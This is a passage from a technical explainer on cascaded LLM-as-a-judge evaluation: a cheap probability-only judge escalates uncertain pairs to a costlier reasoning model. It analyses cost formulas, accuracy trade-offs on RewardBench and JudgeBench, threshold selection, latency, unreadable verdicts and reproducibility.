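A team could collect bare verdicts in both orders for every pair, then ask for reasoned verdicts in both orders only where the first two disagreed. If the first stage costs c₁ per pair, the second costs c₂, and a share e of pairs reach the second stage, the average cost per pair is c₁ + e·c₂. This is less than c₂, the cost of getting reasoned verdicts for every pair, only if e is below 1 − c₁/c₂. In the worked example, c₁ is 3,050 units and c₂ is 7,000, so the team would save money if fewer than 56% of pairs reached the second stage. At 20%, the average cost would be 4,450 units.

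In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade with a much cheaper first stage. JEV is a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. It cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgements, compared with about $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. JEV judged each pair in both orders, and GPT-6 decided when JEV's average confidence was below a threshold.

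The cascade sent 31% of 1,610 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench to GPT-6. It cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 for every pair and was 0.9 points more accurate. The saving was smaller than the share of pairs that JEV settled, probably because GPT-6 reasoned for longer on the hard pairs.

The cascade saves less on harder material. It sent GPT-6 65% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 25% of RewardBench pairs. In a later test on 570 pairs from two new sources, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy there, but it sent GPT-6 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, describes the extreme case, in which a first judge close to chance sends 90 to 100% of items to the next judge and the saving disappears.

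Low confidence was a good sign that order had affected JEV's verdict. Of the 95 verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places, only 3 had a confidence of 0.9 or more. Low confidence was a weaker sign of errors caused by style. On pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborately written, JEV was 13.5 points less accurate than GPT-6, and its confidence was worse at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. A cascade that escalates only order-dependent verdicts can also miss these errors, because a judge that prefers padding can choose the padded answer in both orders.

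The second judge also has to avoid the first one's mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* reports that in rubric-based judging, 96% of the verdicts from other language models repeated JEV's confident errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, cascades that start with JEV matched the best language model on seven test sets for 5.6 to 46.8% of its cost. On one set of pairs, though, the cascade was 3.0 points less accurate than the best single judge, and it was still 1.4 points behind when the threshold was chosen in hindsight.

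Choosing the threshold takes some labelled data. Li and colleagues found that, with about 100 labels, picking the threshold with the best estimated accuracy carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points. Picking it by a cautious lower bound on accuracy reduced the risk to about 5%. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* uses a simpler filter suited to its task, a helper model that removes clear refusals before the debate.

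### Delay, unreadable verdicts and reproducibility

Votes and swapped orders can run at the same time, but the turns of a debate must run one after another. At two seconds a call, a single verdict takes two seconds and the seven-call debate takes 14. With ten requests running at once, the limit Soumik used, the 20,000 calls in the worked example would take a little over an hour and the 140,000 calls nearly eight hours.

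Slow calls make this worse. GPT-6's median time in Li and colleagues' test was 1.89 seconds, but one call in twenty took longer than 3.86 seconds. If delays are independent, about 30% of seven-call debates would include at least one call that slow. The cascade's median delay was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for GPT-6 alone, because most pairs never reached the second stage.

More calls also create more chances for an unreadable response. If 1% of responses lack a readable verdict, about 7% of seven-call debates will contain at least one such response. Turning on reasoning reduced Qwen 3 4B's format errors from as much as 0.7% to below 0.1%, but the 0.6B model failed to give a readable verdict on 13.9% of maths and coding items. Li and colleagues counted invalid responses as errors and retried only failed connections. Retrying until a verdict appears adds to the cost, and leaving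 out the failures can make a judge look better than it is.

The model behind a judge can also change without notice. Soumik called GPT-4o and the Gemini models by names that point to whichever version the provider currently offers, so someone who repeats the experiment may test different models. Soumik published the individual verdicts for this reason. For a debate, only the full transcript shows where two runs diverged. Saved outputs also let a team try a new escalation threshold, length correction or rule for combining verdicts without paying for the calls again.
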